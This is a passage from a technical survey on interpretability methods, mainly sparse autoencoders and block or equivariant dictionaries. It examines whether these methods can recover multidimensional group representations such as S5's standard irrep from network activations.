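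Dictionaries of intermediate size also have exact codes. For example, we can replace "1 goes to 5" with four more specific atoms, such as "1 goes to 5 and 2 goes to 3". Each replacement makes the dictionary larger and the penalty smaller:

| What the atoms record | Atoms | Active at once | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each object's place separately | 25 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Objects 1 and 2 jointly, the others separately | 35 | 4 | 3.57 |
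| Objects 1 and 2 jointly, 3 and 4 jointly, 5 separately | 45 | 3 | 3.13 |
| Objects 1 and 2 jointly, 3, 4 and 5 jointly | 80 | 2 | 2.64 |
| All five objects jointly | 120 | 1 | 2.00 |

Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting, and they observe it in real models when they enlarge a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared the atoms of smaller and larger SAEs. Some atoms in the larger SAEs captured features that were missing from the smaller ones. Others largely represented the same features, split across more atoms to make the code sparser. In the S5 example, the 25 atoms already capture everything, so enlarging the dictionary only adds atoms of the second kind.

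### The orbit in four dimensions

If a network stores only one orbit, as in the input tables of the worked circuit, the orbit's 120 points span a four-dimensional space. With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), each point has length √40, or about 6.3.

The five vectors bᵢ are enough to rebuild all 120 points. The coordinates of a point are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in some order, and an SAE can't use negative coefficients. But the bᵢ sum to zero, so adding 4 to every coefficient changes nothing. The values become 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, which leaves four atoms active for every permutation. At the other extreme, 120 atoms again allow one active atom each. There is also an exact code with 30 atoms, which record which places object 1 occupies, which places objects 1 and 2 occupy between them, and so on up to object 4:

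| Atoms | Active at once | Sum of coefficients | Highest cosine between two atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 17.9 | −0.25 |
| 30 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| 120 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.90 |

A penalty on the number of active atoms would not distinguish the first two dictionaries. The L1 penalty strongly prefers the one with 30.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Suppose a feature fills some patch of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and the SAE may use at most k atoms at a time. If k is at least d, then d atoms rebuild the feature exactly, provided coefficients may be negative. If k is smaller, keeping the error below ε takes at least

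C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. In four dimensions with one active atom, the exponent is 3, so halving the error takes about eight times as many atoms. With two active atoms it takes twice as many. An S5 orbit does not fill any patch of a sphere, so for S5 the number stops growing at 120.

They also show that the L1 penalty favours extra atoms even when the dictionary already contains a basis. When points are spread evenly over a sphere and there is one atom for each axis, the penalty makes the SAE shrink every coefficient a little, which leaves an error in every coordinate. A new atom along the diagonal can correct all d errors at once while adding only one coefficient to the penalty, so including it lowers the loss. Their proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

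### What a reader of each dictionary would conclude

Researchers interpret an atom by looking at the inputs on which it is active. In the dictionary with 25 atoms, each atom would be active on the 24 permutations that send a particular object to a particular place. A reader would conclude that the network tracks cosets, much as Stander and colleagues did from the neurons. That conclusion is correct but incomplete. The reader could not tell from the labels that the 25 atoms span only 16 dimensions, or that composing with another permutation turns each label into another one.

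In the dictionary with 120 atoms, each atom would be active on a single permutation. Any 120 vectors of equal length have such a code, so the activity of the atoms carries no information about the group. The angles between the atoms do carry information about it, because the cosine between the atoms for x and y is a quarter of the standard character at x⁻¹y. A reader who didn't think to compare the atoms would probably conclude that the network had memorised the permutations, which is wrong for a network that answers unseen pairs correctly.

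The five atoms of the orbit would be the hardest to label. Each is active on 96 of the 120 permutations, at one of four strengths, depending on which object occupies a certain place. Many researchers would dismiss such an atom as too dense to interpret, even though these five directions are the ones the network's neurons read.

All of these dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so we can't use it to choose between them. One reason to prefer the coset atoms comes from the network's weights rather than the SAE. The weights that Wu and colleagues measured are constant on the same cosets.

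### A hidden layer holds more than the product

The examples so far assume that the activation contains only ρ(x). A real hidden layer also represents x and y separately, and in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the entries of ρ(xy) accounted for only about a ninth of the variance of the standard neurons.

An SAE that reconstructed everything except the ρ(xy) part would therefore explain almost 89% of the variance, even though it would be missing the only part that affects the answer.

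In the worked circuit, all 14,400 input pairs give different hidden activations, so storing each one as its own atom would take 14,400 atoms. A dictionary with 25 coset atoms each for x, y and xy would need only 75, with 15 active at once, but it would miss about a tenth of the variance, which fits none of the three. The 25 neurons already form an exact and fairly sparse dictionary, since each pair activates exactly ten of them. An SAE with a small budget might add little to them.

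### Regrouping the atoms by angle

If an SAE splits a subspace, one might hope to put the atoms back together afterwards. Engels and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024:

1. Link every two atoms whose cosine similarity is above some threshold, and treat each connected set of atoms as a cluster. (They also used spectral clustering, a more elaborate way of dividing up the same similarities.)
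2. Rebuild each activation from the atoms of one cluster only, and skip the activations on which none of them is active.
3. Look for a shape in the resulting points, either by eye in PCA plots or automatically with the separability and mixture indices.

Their argument for the first step concerns a feature that fills a plane. With only two atoms spanning the plane, both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is therefore likely to learn many atoms in the plane, crowded closely enough that neighbouring atoms are similar.

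In GPT-2, the method found that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order. It found the same for the days and months in Mistral 7B. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was present. The automatic score ranked the three GPT-2 clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, so the search found a few candidates among many clusters that nobody could interpret.

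Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B uses the weekday circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the correct answer for the new day. With the SAE's plane, the average difference at layer 8 was −2.01, so the model scored the new answer higher. A plane fitted directly to the known days gave −2.58. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still worked, with a difference of −2.32, but the fitted plane had almost no effect. In this case, regrouping split atoms recovered a subspace that the model uses in its computation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle does not by itself show that a model can do the arithmetic.

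### Why angles can miss the coset atoms

The coset atoms of S5 have low cosine similarity to one another. Two atoms for the same object or the same place, such as "1 goes to 5" and "1 goes to 4", have a cosine of −1/4. Two that share neither, such as "1 goes to 5" and "2 goes to 3", have a cosine of 1/16. Any clustering threshold above 1/16 therefore puts each of the 25 atoms in its own cluster, so the 16-dimensional space they span never appears as a candidate.

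A threshold just below 1/16 would connect all 25, but in a large model it would connect nearly everything else too. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, about 4% of random pairs of directions have a cosine above 1/16, so each atom in a dictionary of 16,384 would have roughly 680 accidental links. Ignoring the sign of the cosine would help in this case, because accidental cosines with a magnitude of 1/4 or more are extremely rare.

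The method works better on the memorised list. Each of its 120 atoms in the 16-dimensional space has a cosine of 1/2 with the ten that differ from it by a swap. Since swaps generate S5, a threshold slightly below 1/2 puts all 120 atoms in one cluster. For the orbit in four dimensions, any threshold below 0.9 produces a single cluster. The argument that the atoms of one feature lie close together thus holds for S5 only when the SAE has many more atoms than necessary.

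Bhalla and colleagues found a similar weakness in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They took the three most relevant atoms for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of whether two atoms belong together. Cosine similarity did not separate the three groups, but two measures based on which atoms are active together did. The first was the probability that one atom is active given that the other is. The second came from an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that fits a number to each pair of atoms. After accounting for all the other atoms, this number is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

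Many of the coset atoms are mutually exclusive. For example, only one of the five atoms for object 1 is active at a time. An Ising model should pick up this pattern even though the atoms' directions are far apart. Bhalla and colleagues caution that regrouping atoms this way is unreliable when single atoms respond to several unrelated things.

Another option is to look at more than two atoms at a time. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts atoms into groups that each lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, and keeps the groups whose estimated dimension is at least three. The 25 coset atoms fit that description because they span only 16 dimensions.

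### Atoms that tile a circle or a sphere

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that SAEs split multidimensional features in practice, though how much they split them depends on the data. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. As they added atoms, each atom covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of atoms. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms.

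They worried that an SAE might use its atoms to tile common features instead of finding rare ones. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took up so many atoms that an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features. They did not settle whether this happens in real models, and one of their results suggests it may not. When the points' distances from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension.

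The S5 codes suggest why variation in strength matters. Suppose the network stores ρ(x) at different strengths on different inputs. The coset code works equally well at every strength because it needs no threshold, but the memorised list needs one. At any strength, the right atom's dot product is only twice the next largest. So if some activations are at least twice as strong as others, a threshold high enough to zero out the wrong atoms on the strong activations also zeroes out the right atom on the weak ones. No other choice of encoder directions improves on this factor of two. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would avoid the problem, because it selects the largest coefficient whatever its size.

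In the toy networks, each permutation has one fixed row in each input table, so its strength never varies. As with the hollow spheres, we should therefore expect an SAE with an L1 penalty to drift towards memorisation. The SAE would be more likely to learn the coset code in a language model that represented an arrangement of five people with varying strength.

Bhalla and colleagues have made the most detailed measurements on real language models, and they distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole feature. In shattering, different atoms cover different parts of the feature and are rarely active together; the 120-atom list is a pure case of this. In dilution, many partly redundant atoms overlap, and no small group spans the feature.

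They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and tori, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four atoms were active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they picked atoms one by one in order of usefulness. The variance explained levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the dimension of the concept's subspace, so they classed these SAEs as diluted. For calendar years, some atoms responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years.

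Dalili and Mahdavi report a similar result for months in Mistral 7B. They selected 77 atoms that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the 77 atoms' total activity on those words. None of these concepts has more than a few dimensions. Nobody has yet measured what a sparse dictionary does to a feature of four or more dimensions on which a non-abelian group acts.

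### Different seeds, different atoms

If several dictionaries are equally good, the random starting weights may decide which one the SAE learns. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted an atom as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them. With ten times the usual amount of training data, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

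Together, the unstable atoms occupied a lower-dimensional part of the activation space than the stable ones, and the main directions of one SAE's unstable atoms also described those of the other SAEs well. To test whether a shared subspace could cause this, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but an atom in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

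S5 gives an exact example of the same ambiguity. The 45-atom dictionary in the first table pairs object 1 with 2 and object 3 with 4. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 works exactly as well. The two dictionaries share the five atoms for object 5, but none of the other 40 atoms in one has a cosine above 0.56 with any atom in the other, so by the 0.7 criterion they would all count as missing. Yet both dictionaries span the same 16-dimensional subspace. There are 15 ways to choose the two pairs, and another 15 if we pair places instead of objects. The dictionaries with 25 and 120 atoms do not have this ambiguity, because relabelling the objects or places only reorders their atoms.

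More data would not resolve such a tie. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same atoms, but only under several assumptions, including that the best dictionary is unique. In the paper's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, although only 2% of its atoms closely matched those of the larger run, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

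Multidimensional features may not explain all instability. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their artificial example shows only a possible cause. In GPT-2, removing the unstable atoms barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, whereas the standard irrep is essential to an S5 network. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable atoms in the same tests, but their reconstruction was worse.

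Agreement between subspaces also has to be compared with a baseline, because two large subspaces overlap by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the overlap between seeds for one cluster of atoms in each of nine models, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. In GPT-2, where the cluster spans 455 dimensions, the score was 0.68, but random subspaces of that size would score 0.59. In Pythia-6.9B, where it spans 114, the score was 0.27, against 0.03 for random subspaces. The overlap exceeded chance in all nine models but was far from complete. Chance overlap would be much easier to rule out for a four-dimensional or 16-dimensional irrep, since two random subspaces of that size in a large model hardly overlap.

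### What happens on networks that learn groups

No published study appears to have trained a sparse dictionary on a network that composes elements of a non-abelian group, so the S5 codes above remain predictions.

The closest experiment concerns modular addition. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a training penalty that pushes a crosscoder to explain each neuron's activity on each input mostly through one feature. On a small language model that writes children's stories, the penalty could raise the largest feature's share to 92% while increasing the reconstruction loss by only 25%. On a transformer trained on modular addition, the reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60%. The paper's explanation is that each of the transformer's neurons carries both a sine and a cosine, and the network needs both.

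A crosscoder trained on an S5 network would probably have the same problem, because each neuron in the circuit needs both its x term and its y term. But the experiment does not show whether the crosscoder's features were arcs of the circle, pairs of axes or single numbers, and we would want to know this for an irrep.

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds a known symmetry of the data, such as rotation of images, into the dictionary. The SAE gives all rotated versions of an image the same coefficients, and a separate linear map accounts for how rotation changes the activations. The group in that work is cyclic, and therefore abelian, and it acts on the network's inputs. In an S5 network the inputs are the group elements themselves, so giving all 120 of them the same coefficients would erase the information the network needs to compute the product.

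## Which methods could recover the subspace whole?

An ordinary SAE can split an irrep into many atoms because its penalty applies to each coefficient separately. Several other methods look for whole subspaces. They differ mainly in what the analyst must know beforehand: the group and the group element behind each activation, a few transformations that the network might track, or nothing about groups.

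### When the analyst knows the group

If we know which permutation each activation belongs to, one formula extracts the part that lies in a given irrep. Let f be a function on S5, such as one neuron's input weights. Its component in the matrix-entry space of an irrep with dimension d and character χ is

f_ρ(x) = (d/120) Σ χ(xy⁻¹) f(y),

where the sum runs over all 120 permutations y. This gives the same result as the projections that Chughtai and colleagues used on their S5 networks. He and colleagues describe it as a Fourier transform on the group, with a block of d² coefficients for each irrep where an abelian group would have one number per frequency.

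The calculation takes little compute, but it requires the group's characters, a label for every activation, and an activation for each of the 120 elements. If some elements are missing, the spaces of different irreps are no longer perpendicular in general, so the components mix.

Language models rarely meet these conditions. Text is not labelled with group elements, and ten people who change seats in a story can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

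### Estimating one map per transformation

Suppose we suspect that a model tracks the seats of five people. We can collect pairs of activations from before and after the same change, such as a swap of seats 1 and 2, and fit the matrix T that minimises

Σ |h(after) − T h(before)|².

Two fitted maps are enough for S5, one for a swap of neighbouring seats and one for a cycle that moves everyone along by one, because these two permutations generate the group. Every permutation therefore preserves any subspace that both maps preserve. The remaining step is simultaneous block-diagonalisation, which means finding coordinates in which the fitted matrices share the same pattern of blocks.

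The 3 × 3 permutation matrices of S3 show how this works. Let A swap the first two coordinates and B the last two:

- A has rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- B has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

We look for matrices X that commute with both A and B. Commuting with A means that X stays the same when we swap its first two rows and its first two columns, and commuting with B means the same for the last two. All three diagonal entries of X must therefore be equal, and so must all six off-diagonal entries. Every solution has the form pI + qJ, where J is the matrix of ones.

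J multiplies (1, 1, 1) by 3 and sends every vector whose coordinates sum to zero to 0. Since A and B commute with J, they map each of its eigenspaces to itself. This gives one trivial line and one plane. In the coordinates (1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6, the matrices become:

- A: rows (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- B: rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, √3/2) and (0, √3/2, −1/2).

Both matrices now have a 1 × 1 block followed by a 2 × 2 block. The plane cannot split further, because a split would produce a commuting matrix that is not of the form pI + qJ, and every commuting matrix has that form. *Identical synchronization of nonidentical oscillators* (2017) calls a decomposition whose blocks cannot be split further the finest one, and *Algorithms for Simultaneous Block Triangularization and Block Diagonalization of Sets of Matrices* (2021) gives a procedure for finding it.

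The finest decomposition is not always unique. If a network stores all 16 entries of ρ(x) and we compose only from the left, each column of the matrix is a copy of the standard irrep, but linear combinations of the columns give other, equally valid sets of four copies. The method then determines the 16-dimensional space but no particular four-dimensional part of it. Adding maps for composition from the right removes the ambiguity.

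### Noise and approximate symmetry

The exact method fails if the matrices contain any errors, and fitted matrices do. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2020) points out, for a closely related version of the problem, that noise generally leaves only multiples of the identity as exact solutions. Such a matrix has a single eigenspace, so it can't be used to separate the blocks.

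The remedy is to accept matrices that almost commute. In the S3 example, take X with squared entries summing to 1 and measure

√( |AX − XA|² + |BX − XB|² ).

Without noise, this is zero for two independent choices of X and at least 1.41 for every X perpendicular to them. Small errors in A and B raise one of the two zeros in proportion to the errors, while the values that started at 1.41 or more stay near or above 1.41. The gap between the two small values and the rest shows that there are two blocks. As the errors grow, the gap closes, and the analyst has to choose a cutoff.

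A network can also stretch its activation space, so that the group no longer acts by rotations and reflections. The line and the plane then need not be perpendicular. The definition in *Identical synchronization of nonidentical oscillators* uses the group's matrices and their transposes. Including the transposes changes nothing for rotations and reflections, because each transpose is the matrix's inverse, but in a stretched space the transposes can mix subspaces that the group's matrices do not.

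Real models may follow the group only roughly. We can test this by checking whether applying the fitted swap map twice returns the original activation, and by measuring how much of the variance in a candidate subspace each map moves out of it. Both tests should use held-out pairs, because a map between 4,096-dimensional activations has almost 17 million entries and can fit a few thousand training pairs perfectly without generalizing. Reducing the activations to their main principal components makes the fit easier, but it could discard a low-variance part that the answer depends on, such as the ρ(xy) term in the main S5 network.

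### Networks trained to make the maps linear

Most methods that estimate such maps train new encoders instead of examining existing networks. In *Unsupervised Learning of Equivariant Structure from Sequences*, Miyato, Koyama and Fukumizu (2022) used short image sequences in which the same change happens at every step. For each sequence, they fitted a matrix that maps the first image's encoding to the second's, applied it again, and trained the encoder and a decoder to predict the third image.

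They then searched for coordinates that split all the fitted matrices into blocks. Their method links two coordinates whenever some matrix mixes them, treats each connected group as a block, and adjusts the coordinates to increase the number of groups. On images of a coloured object in a room, each block controlled one property, such as wall colour or object size.

A comparison by Miyato and colleagues shows why held-out tests matter. In one variant of their method, a neural network predicted the matrix, replacing the least-squares fit. The variant's prediction error was slightly lower, 2.09 against 2.74. But when they applied the matrix from one sequence to another with the same change, the variant's error rose to 217.73, while the error with the fitted matrix was 2.87. The variant's matrices depended on details of the individual images.

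The properties of those room images change independently, so the transformations commute and their real irreps are at most two-dimensional. The method failed to generate images of objects rotating in three dimensions. Miyato and colleagues suggest it failed because each image shows only part of the object, so the transition from one image to the next is not invertible.

*Neural Fourier Transform* (2023) extends the approach to cases where the analyst knows the group, or even the exact transformation between two observations. Without either kind of knowledge, the method recovered the main frequencies of distorted periodic signals, missing 3.5% of them and adding 2.2% false ones over 100 random sets of frequencies. For three-dimensional rotations, the researchers supplied the irreps, up to one with 17 dimensions, so the encoder learned to use them without having to discover them.

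*Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) came closer to discovery. Its encoder receives several pairs related by the same unknown transformation, fits a matrix to them, and learns to pick out the correct result of applying that matrix to another example. On synthetic data with rotations, with rotations and reflections, and with general invertible maps of three-dimensional space, it recovered the hidden coordinates, explaining more than 99% of their variance. Accuracy on new pairs peaked when the encoder had the correct number of dimensions, so an analyst could use that peak to choose the dimension. In theory the method needs one more pair than there are dimensions, but in practice it needed about six to eight times as many.

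The encoder in that work is nonlinear. A linear encoder explained only 60% to 71% of the variance, because the data had passed through a nonlinear function. But if a nonlinear encoder trained on a language model's activations produces a clean irrep, the encoder might have built it from information the model stores in another form. A least-squares fit directly on the activations avoids this problem.

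### Equivariant autoencoders and group crosscoders

Equivariant SAEs, which give all transformed versions of an input the same coefficients, do fit such maps to existing networks. A later version of *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* goes beyond cyclic groups to the non-abelian group D4, the eight rotations and reflections of a square. It learns one matrix for a quarter turn of the image and another for a flip, and combines them to predict the activations for all eight versions of the image.

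The table compares the variance these matrices explain for D4 with the variance explained by assuming the activations do not change. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the change in activations that the matrices account for.

| Network and images | Learned matrices | No change assumed | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, simple shapes | 97.3% | 20.0% | 97% |
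| Fully connected network, simple shapes | 97.2% | 68.6% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 98.4% | 95.0% | 68% |
| Galaxy classifier, galaxies | 95.1% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Blood-cell model, blood cells | 88.8% | 80.6% | 42% |

Linear maps describe the two small networks well. In the galaxy and blood-cell models, they leave more than half of the change unexplained, even though the first column looks almost as good. Block-diagonalising the matrices for those two models would therefore give at best an approximate irrep.

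Classifiers trained on the output of equivariant SAEs were more accurate than those trained on the output of ordinary SAEs, but the equivariant SAEs were generally worse at reconstructing the activations of the three larger models. The irreps of D4 have at most two dimensions, and the paper leaves larger and continuous groups to future work.

A group crosscoder learns a separate direction for each transformed version of an input. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), the encoder reads the activation for an image, and the decoder reconstructs the activations for all 32 rotated and reflected versions of it, so each feature has 32 directions. If the group acts linearly, these directions form an orbit, and their span is closed under the group. The experiment used a layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Its group, the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon,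 again has no irreps above two dimensions.

For S5, each feature would need 120 directions. If these spanned only four dimensions, that would be a clear sign of the standard irrep, but the analyst would still have to specify how each of the 120 permutations changes every input.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

When nobody knows which group to look for, a dictionary can use blocks of directions as its units. A block with index j has a matrix Dⱼ of b perpendicular directions and a vector zⱼ of b coefficients. One version of training minimises

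|h − Σⱼ Dⱼzⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

so the penalty depends on the length of each block's coefficient vector, not on the sum of its coefficients. Rotating the axes inside a block leaves that length unchanged. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested this version and two others that have no penalty and keep only the k longest blocks.

For the standard irrep of S5, a single block with 16 directions can hold every matrix ρ(x). Each column of ρ(x) has length 1, so the whole matrix has length 2, and the block pays the same penalty for every permutation. As with single atoms, no exact code can cost less than this length, so adding atoms or blocks cannot lower the loss. The following calculation compares this block with other exact dictionaries:

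| Dictionary | Active at once | Penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 coset atoms | 5 | 4 |
| 120 atoms, one per permutation | 1 | 2 |
| 4 blocks of 4 directions, one per matrix column | 4 | 4 |
| 20 blocks of 4 directions, one per coset of a six-element subgroup | 1 | 2 |
| 1 block of 16 directions | 1 | 2 |

The 16-dimensional block does only as well as the memorised list, although it needs 16 directions instead of 120 and works at any strength of the feature. Because the two do equally well, there is no training pressure to split the block, but also no strong pressure to assemble one from pieces.

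If the blocks are too small, the penalty is again lower for a dictionary that lists groups of permutations. For example, the six-element subgroup in the table consists of the powers of a permutation that cycles three objects and swaps the other two. Its matrices span only four dimensions, so 20 blocks can cover all the permutations, six to a block. The penalty is then half as large as when each matrix column has its own block.

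### What block dictionaries have found

Fel and colleagues tested three versions of their method on artificial data made by summing lines and curved shapes. Across the three versions, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of a shape's variance on average, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The best possible result was 99%.

Fel and colleagues also trained block dictionaries on DINOv3, a vision model. Reconstruction always improved with larger blocks, so they could not use it to find the right size. They instead counted the bits needed to transmit an activation: which blocks are active, their coefficients, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary itself. Blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest bits. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block still used only about three, measured as total variance divided by the variance in the strongest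 direction.

This measure can understate the size of a feature. In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found a 16-dimensional block that represents the orientation of curves. Three frequencies, each in its own plane, carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. If each plane's variance is split evenly between its two directions, the measure gives about 3.4, although the three planes span six dimensions. The standard irrep's 16 matrix entries would give 16, because their variance is equal in every direction.

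The curve block also shows that a block need not be an irrep. Rotation acts on each of its three planes separately, so the group splits the block even though the network uses the planes together. The penalty favours such mergers. Suppose an S5 network stores the standard matrix with length 2 and the sign with length 1. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 for separate blocks, but √5 ≈ 2.24 for a merged block of 17 directions. Simultaneous block-diagonalisation could separate the two irreps afterwards, but it requires maps for the group's action.

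Counting bits could also give the wrong answer for S5. Naming one of 120 memorised atoms takes about 6.9 bits. Sending 16 coefficients separately, with the 20% error that Fel and colleagues allowed, takes roughly 19 bits if we treat each coefficient as normally distributed. With enough data, the bits needed to describe the dictionary become negligible, so this criterion would favour the memorised list.

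### Blocks that split and merge

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) independently tested the method on 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines. The best-matching blocks explained 77% of the features' variance on average, compared with 36% for single SAE atoms and 65% for the better of two methods that regroup SAE atoms after training. When some features tended to occur together, the blocks still explained 77%, but the better regrouping method fell to 59%.

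Even so, some features split across two blocks, into parts nearly perpendicular to each other. Which features split changed with the random seed, and some still split when the number of blocks was reduced to one per feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that the two blocks start learning the same feature early in training and then diverge, but they do not fully understand why.

The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, considers blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. It raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on data with correlated features. On the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, ordinary block dictionaries split most features among several blocks.

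Choosing the block size remains unsolved. With three directions in every block, one block sometimes captured three unrelated one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram then mixed blocks of one, two and three directions, but all four training methods they tried failed. A different assignment of features to blocks had a lower loss, but training did not reach it because moving a feature between blocks first raises the loss. An S5 network would need an even wider range of block sizes, from one direction for the sign to 16 or more for the larger irreps.

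Dalili and Mahdavi handle block size by adding a penalty that shrinks unneeded directions within a block. They prove that, in an idealised setting with a single feature, their objective is lowest when one block recovers the feature's whole subspace. In Mistral 7B, they selected eight blocks that responded to names of months. Two of these accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' activity, and one of the two contained all twelve months in a ring. In GPT-2, a few coefficients from their blocks predicted members of a concept, such as individual months, more accurately than a few from an SAE of matched size, but the blocks reconstructed the activations less well.

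### Building the matrices into the network

Huh (2025), in *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning*, avoids the search for a subspace by designing a network that must use matrices. For an operation on n elements, the network, called HyperCube, stores three n × n matrices for each element, one for each role the element can play: left input, right input and answer. Its score for c as the product of a and b is

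score(a, b, c) = (1/n) trace(AₐB_bC_c).

Training fits the known entries of the operation table, with a penalty that pushes the matrices towards unitary ones (for real matrices, rotations and reflections). Given 60% of the table for S3, the network recovered the rest exactly. A single change of coordinates, applied to all the matrices, splits them into the trivial irrep, the sign irrep and two copies of the two-dimensional irrep. Together, these make up the group's representation on functions of its own elements.

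On S5, HyperCube reached perfect accuracy after training on about 18% of the multiplication table, or roughly 2,600 products. A version that shares one set of matrices among the three roles needed about 5%, or 720 products, and learned about 1,000 times faster than a transformer. If the S5 solution has the same form as the S3 one, it contains all seven irreps, including the six-dimensional one that ordinary networks never learned. Huh conjectures, but does not prove, that this form is the unique best solution for every finite group.

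HyperCube needs the number of elements in advance, and its three sets of matrices for S5 have 3 × 120³ (about 5.2 million) entries. Restricting the matrices to a band around the diagonal reduced the number of entries without much loss of accuracy. The method explains a table of products, but not the activations of a separately trained network.

Apart from projection onto known irreps, nobody appears to have tried these methods on the activations of a network that composes permutations. Their record on irreps of three or more dimensions is as follows:

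| Method | Tried on irreps of three or more dimensions? |
|---|---|
| Projection onto known irreps | Yes, up to five dimensions in trained S5 and S6 networks |
| Block-diagonalising fitted maps (Miyato and colleagues) | Attempted with three-dimensional rotations, but failed |
| *Neural Fourier Transform* | Yes, up to 17 dimensions, with the irreps supplied |
| *Equivariance by Contrast* | Yes, three to nine dimensions, in a newly trained encoder |
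| Equivariant SAEs | No, two at most |
| Group crosscoders | No, two at most |
| Block dictionaries | Only on shapes such as spheres, without a group action |
| HyperCube | Yes, on the S5 table, though Huh displays the irreps for S3 |
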